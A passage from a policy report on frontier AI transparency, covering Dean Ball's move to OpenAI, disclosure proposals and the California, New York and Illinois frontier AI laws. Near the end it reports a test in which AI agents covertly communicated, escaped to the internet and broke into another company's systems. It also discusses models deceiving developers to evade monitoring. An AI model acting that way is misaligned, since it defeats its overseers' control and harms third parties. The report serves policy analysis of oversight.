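Ball spoke more pointedly about internal models in June 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He said that public release triggers the rules governments think about, while "a lot of the really important decisions" would concern internal deployments. Threshold disclosure was meant to address this gap, but the remedy he mentioned was supervision with auditing or independent verification. He was also alarmed by a new federal program of voluntary testing before release. Intelligence agencies would run it and its details would be classified, so they might test models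 the public had never heard of against standards nobody could disclose. That is close to the secrecy he and Kokotajlo had warned about in TIME.

On July 6, 2026, Ball joined OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described a job shaping the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, Ball said his ideas about labs would remain "hopelessly abstract" unless he went inside one. This supports the op-ed's claim that knowledge is unevenly spread, because even a former White House official with good contacts at the labs felt he had to join one to learn what he needed.

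Ball kept the right to write without OpenAI's approval and to disagree with its leaders in public. He made an exception for confidential company plans, including future products, so he presumably could not tell readers that an unreleased OpenAI model had crossed a capability threshold unless the company agreed.

That November, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026) described how frontier AI systems had found critical flaws in the internet's core infrastructure. He expected another capability with both good and bad uses to arrive soon and cause its own emergency. Earlier notice would give people more time to prepare, although the essay was mainly about longer-term questions.

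### Disclosing how labs use AI to build AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants more than a notice and would give the government a larger role than Ball would. In August 2026, ARI (2026) published a blueprint for a federal law that would set minimum standards for safety plans, require independent checks and give the government more information about frontier development. The government would examine each covered developer from the outset and test its models. It could also intervene if a threat emerged faster than the standards could change, subject to prompt court review. These are roughly the two powers that Mowshowitz had found missing from the op-ed. Developers would also have to make quarterly disclosures about automated AI research and report material changes within four business days.

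In October the group followed with a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, this would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in that work. These disclosures would show whether a lab is using a model for AI research, whereas a threshold notice might show only that the model can do it. They could also reveal a gradual change in which no single model crosses a threshold.

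The main problem is that labs can barely measure what they would have to describe. Anthropic, for example, was unsure whether AI had doubled the pace of its research, so a single reported figure could mislead. Detailed answers might also help rivals. Sending the answers only to officials would reduce that risk, but the public would then depend on those officials to say when something important had changed.

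In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, asked Congress to legislate on transparency about the risks of automated AI research, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and specifications of model behavior. The last two match measures in the op-ed, though the institute may not have taken them from it. The institute also asked for a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute.

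### Releasing the model

On December 2, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposed an amendment to an idea from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. Amodei had suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a lab may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would require the lab to make the model itself publicly available for at least 90 days before using it this way. The lab in the earlier invented example released its model on day 120, so under Patel's rule it could not use the model to build a successor until day 210. In the original timetable, its researchers had the model on day 20.

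A threshold notice would come much sooner, but people would learn far more from a released model because they could try it themselves. AI 2040 likewise ranks direct access above test results and descriptions of a model's behavior.

The main drawback is that releasing a very capable model could be dangerous. Patel would give labs time to build safeguards first, and he argues that if a lab can't control a model well enough for public use, it certainly shouldn't let the model build its successor. This argument is persuasive for a model that might deceive its developers, but less so for misuse. If strangers could trick a model into helping with a biological weapon, releasing it might be dangerous, but it might still do useful research for the lab's own staff, who aren't trying to trick it.

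Patel would also let the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up. Users then couldn't test the ability that makes the waiting period necessary, and the public would still need a notice or an outside evaluation to learn about it. The rule also lets labs keep a model secret if they use it only for other work, such as finding software flaws, though threshold disclosure could still cover that model.

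## How much of the proposal is in later state laws?

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI since the op-ed, and none requires a lab to tell the public when a model first reaches a capability threshold. Large developers must publish safety plans that contain thresholds and must report on each model at release, but what they tell the state about internal deployment stays confidential. California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. No state requires a model spec or a full safety case.

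### Which laws are in force

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but as of December 2026 only California's is in force. Governor Newsom signed that law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted its law on July 6, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but the Illinois law gives developers until 2028 to publish safety plans and hire auditors, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*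 (2026).

The three laws cover nearly the same companies and risks. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the important duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that train frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

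These definitions leave out beneficial breakthroughs, which Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted the public to hear about. They also leave out any dangerous model trained with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act during a debate over preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). That same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however, and Merken and Scarcella reported in September 2026, in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, that no single federal law was aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.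 SB 53 would give way to a federal law that preempted it. All three states also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if officials find it equivalent or stricter.

### What California requires

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, the statute's name for a safety plan. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it manages risks from internal use. This duty applies whether or not the company has discovered anything. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A lab could still raise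 a threshold as a model approached it, but it would soon have to explain the change in public.

California doesn't set the thresholds itself. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach". But a large developer that departs from its own framework now breaks the law, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. When Ball and Kokotajlo wrote their proposal, such frameworks were mostly voluntary promises.

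A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety results and GPT-4.1's missing system card would have violated this requirement if the law had been in force in early 2025, provided those models were above the computing limit. The requirement doesn't cover internal deployment, because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

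Every three months, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

This duty comes closest to threshold disclosure. It applies before release, and a lab could hardly summarize its risks honestly without mentioning that a model had crossed a threshold. But the public never sees the summary, and a lab that discovers a crossing the day after filing can wait until the next summary is due to report it.

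Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Members of the public can report incidents too. There are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or injury;
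- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

None of these descriptions covers a newly discovered ability. That is odd, because the Legislature justified incident reporting partly as a way for government to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". Officials would learn of a dangerous capability through these reports only after it had hurt someone or the model had deceived its developer. Starting in 2027, the office will give the governor and Legislature an anonymized annual summary of the incidents.

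The whistleblower chapter protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A developer may not prevent them from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, or retaliate if they do. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

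SB 53 supports the whistleblowing that Ball relies on. It makes departing from a published framework illegal, so even employees outside safety roles can report a departure under California's general whistleblower law. They have less protection when they warn about a danger that breaks no law. Kokotajlo's idea of a hotline to technical experts is only partly realized, because the Attorney General runs the state hotline. The final amendments to the bill removed protection for contractors, who may include outside testers.

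### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's amendments brought the RAISE Act largely into line with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it happened, and they must send internal-risk summaries quarterly unless the office agrees to another schedule. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each.

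The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on whistleblower protections, the one measure that Ball had called essential. Earlier drafts included these protections and outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois kept whistleblower protections much like California's and adopted New York's 72-hour deadline and higher penalties. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency, and incident reports also go to the Attorney General. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, which no other state requires, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

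The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted versions of what a developer publishes and to anything else they reasonably need. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

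These audits partly meet Mowshowitz and Labenz's demand that someone check what labs disclose. They also resemble the private verification that Ball came to favor, although Illinois requires them. An auditor might find that a lab had ignored strong evidence that a model had crossed a threshold. The public could learn of this a year or more after the fact, if the redactions allowed it.

### The laws against the op-ed

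| Op-ed measure | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice when a lab first observes a major capability | No; confidential summaries of internal risk go to the state | No; same as California | No; same as California |
| Published model spec | No | No | No |
| Published safety case | Partly; risk summaries at release | Partly; same as California | Partly; same, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
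| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for safety staff | Not in this law | Yes, mainly for safety staff |

Threshold disclosure depends on labs having published plans that include thresholds, and state laws now require those plans. The laws don't make labs announce that a model has crossed a threshold.

The closest requirement to publishing a model spec is that a transparency report must give a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Customers can learn from this what they may do with the model, but not whose instructions take priority, which was Kokotajlo's main concern.

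A lab can satisfy the release requirement by publishing a full safety case or by just summarizing its tests and their results, without arguing that they show the model is safe. No state requires developers to publish even a summary for internal models.

### Who would learn what, and when

In the earlier example, a lab's model reaches the cyberattack threshold on day 0, goes into internal use on day 20 and is released publicly on day 120. Suppose that all three laws apply in full and that the lab files its quarterly summaries on day 0, before assessing the new model.

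The lab would not have to tell anyone outside it anything on day 0 or day 20. Around day 90, officials in the three states would receive a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. The public would get the transparency report on day 120. The officials would therefore have about 30 days' warning and the public would have none. If the lab had to publish a threshold notice immediately, both would have 120 days. If the lab chose a six-month schedule in California, and the state considered that reasonable, officials there would receive the summary two months after the lab published the system card.

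A whistleblower or an incident report could get the news to officials sooner, but not to the public. If the lab discovered on day 60 that the model had been deceiving it to escape monitoring, and the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, the lab would have to report this to New York and Illinois by day 63 and to California by day 75. Those reports are also exempt from public records requests.

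If the lab never released the model, it would keep sending summaries to the states but would never have to publish a transparency report.

### Bills that came closer

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required more public disclosure. The Assembly committee's analysis lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns. One removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. Others dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed the definitions of some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. A published risk assessment of an internal model could have served much the same purpose as a notice that the model had crossed a threshold.

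The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected even to the confidential version, arguing that quarterly summaries were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of them. The Legislature stated in the act that publishing such reports could threaten public safety. This is a good reason to withhold a detailed assessment, which might describe a model's weaknesses, but a much weaker reason to withhold the single sentence that Ball and Kokotajlo asked for.

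A bill in Congress, described by Merken and Scarcella, would require companies to report dangerous behavior by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight. It would cover some events before they caused harm, which the state laws mostly don't. But a lab might not have to report that its model could help design a biological weapon if the model hadn't behaved dangerously.

New York might be able to add threshold disclosure without passing another law. Under the RAISE Act, the new office can make rules and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. A short public notice about crossed thresholds would fit that purpose. Developers would probably argue that this wording lets the office consider new requirements but not impose them.

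### Early tests of the approach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents with the usual safeguards turned off. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. Narayan (2026) recounts in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that the agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

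The op-ed was about this kind of internal model, but it is unclear whether California's incident rule covers what happened. Unless the break-in caused deaths, injuries or damage on the scale of a catastrophe, only the clause on deception could apply. Lawyers could argue over whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely evaded its controls, and over whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly anyway. Merken and Scarcella concluded that a company that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to publish it.

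In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) wrote that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and must strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI systems. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state still has to settle basic questions, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

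Singer and colleagues defend the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, which is close to Kokotajlo's reason for wanting transparency first. But much of the evidence about internal models will reach only a few officials, who can't easily share it. Narayan suggests that New York could pass confidential reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. More officials would then know about internal models, though the public still wouldn't.

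### Did the op-ed influence the laws?

The op-ed overlaps with SB 53 and may have influenced it, but the main documents behind the law cite other sources. The Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 drew on SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and a report that Newsom had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The Legislature also credited the group of experts behind that report in the act's opening findings.

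Newsom asked for *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in September 2024, before the op-ed appeared. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents, an approach they summed up as "trust but verify". The report cites work on safety cases and internal deployment, and the reporting scheme of Kolt and colleagues, but nothing by Ball or Kokotajlo.

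Bommasani and colleagues discuss "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that Kokotajlo signed before the op-ed. The Assembly committee cites *AI 2027*, a forecast he co-wrote, in a footnote about when AGI might arrive, and lists his AI Futures Project among the bill's supporters. None of these references connects the op-ed to the text of the law. Neither Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, nor Anthropic mentions the op-ed in the statements of support that the committee reproduced.

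Ball preferred SB 53 to its predecessor. In August 2025 he wrote that its drafters had shown respect for technical reality and some legislative restraint. Later, before joining OpenAI, he served on the advisory group for *Trust but Verify*. That report came out more than a year after SB 53 became law, so his role in it isn't evidence of where the law came from.

The sources of the New York and Illinois laws are clearer. New York's final text repeats long passages of California's, and Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois based its law on the California and New York bills. The whistleblower protections probably come from the similar clause in SB 1047 that Ball and Kokotajlo had recommended, so at least this resemblance to their proposal would exist even if they had never written the op-ed.
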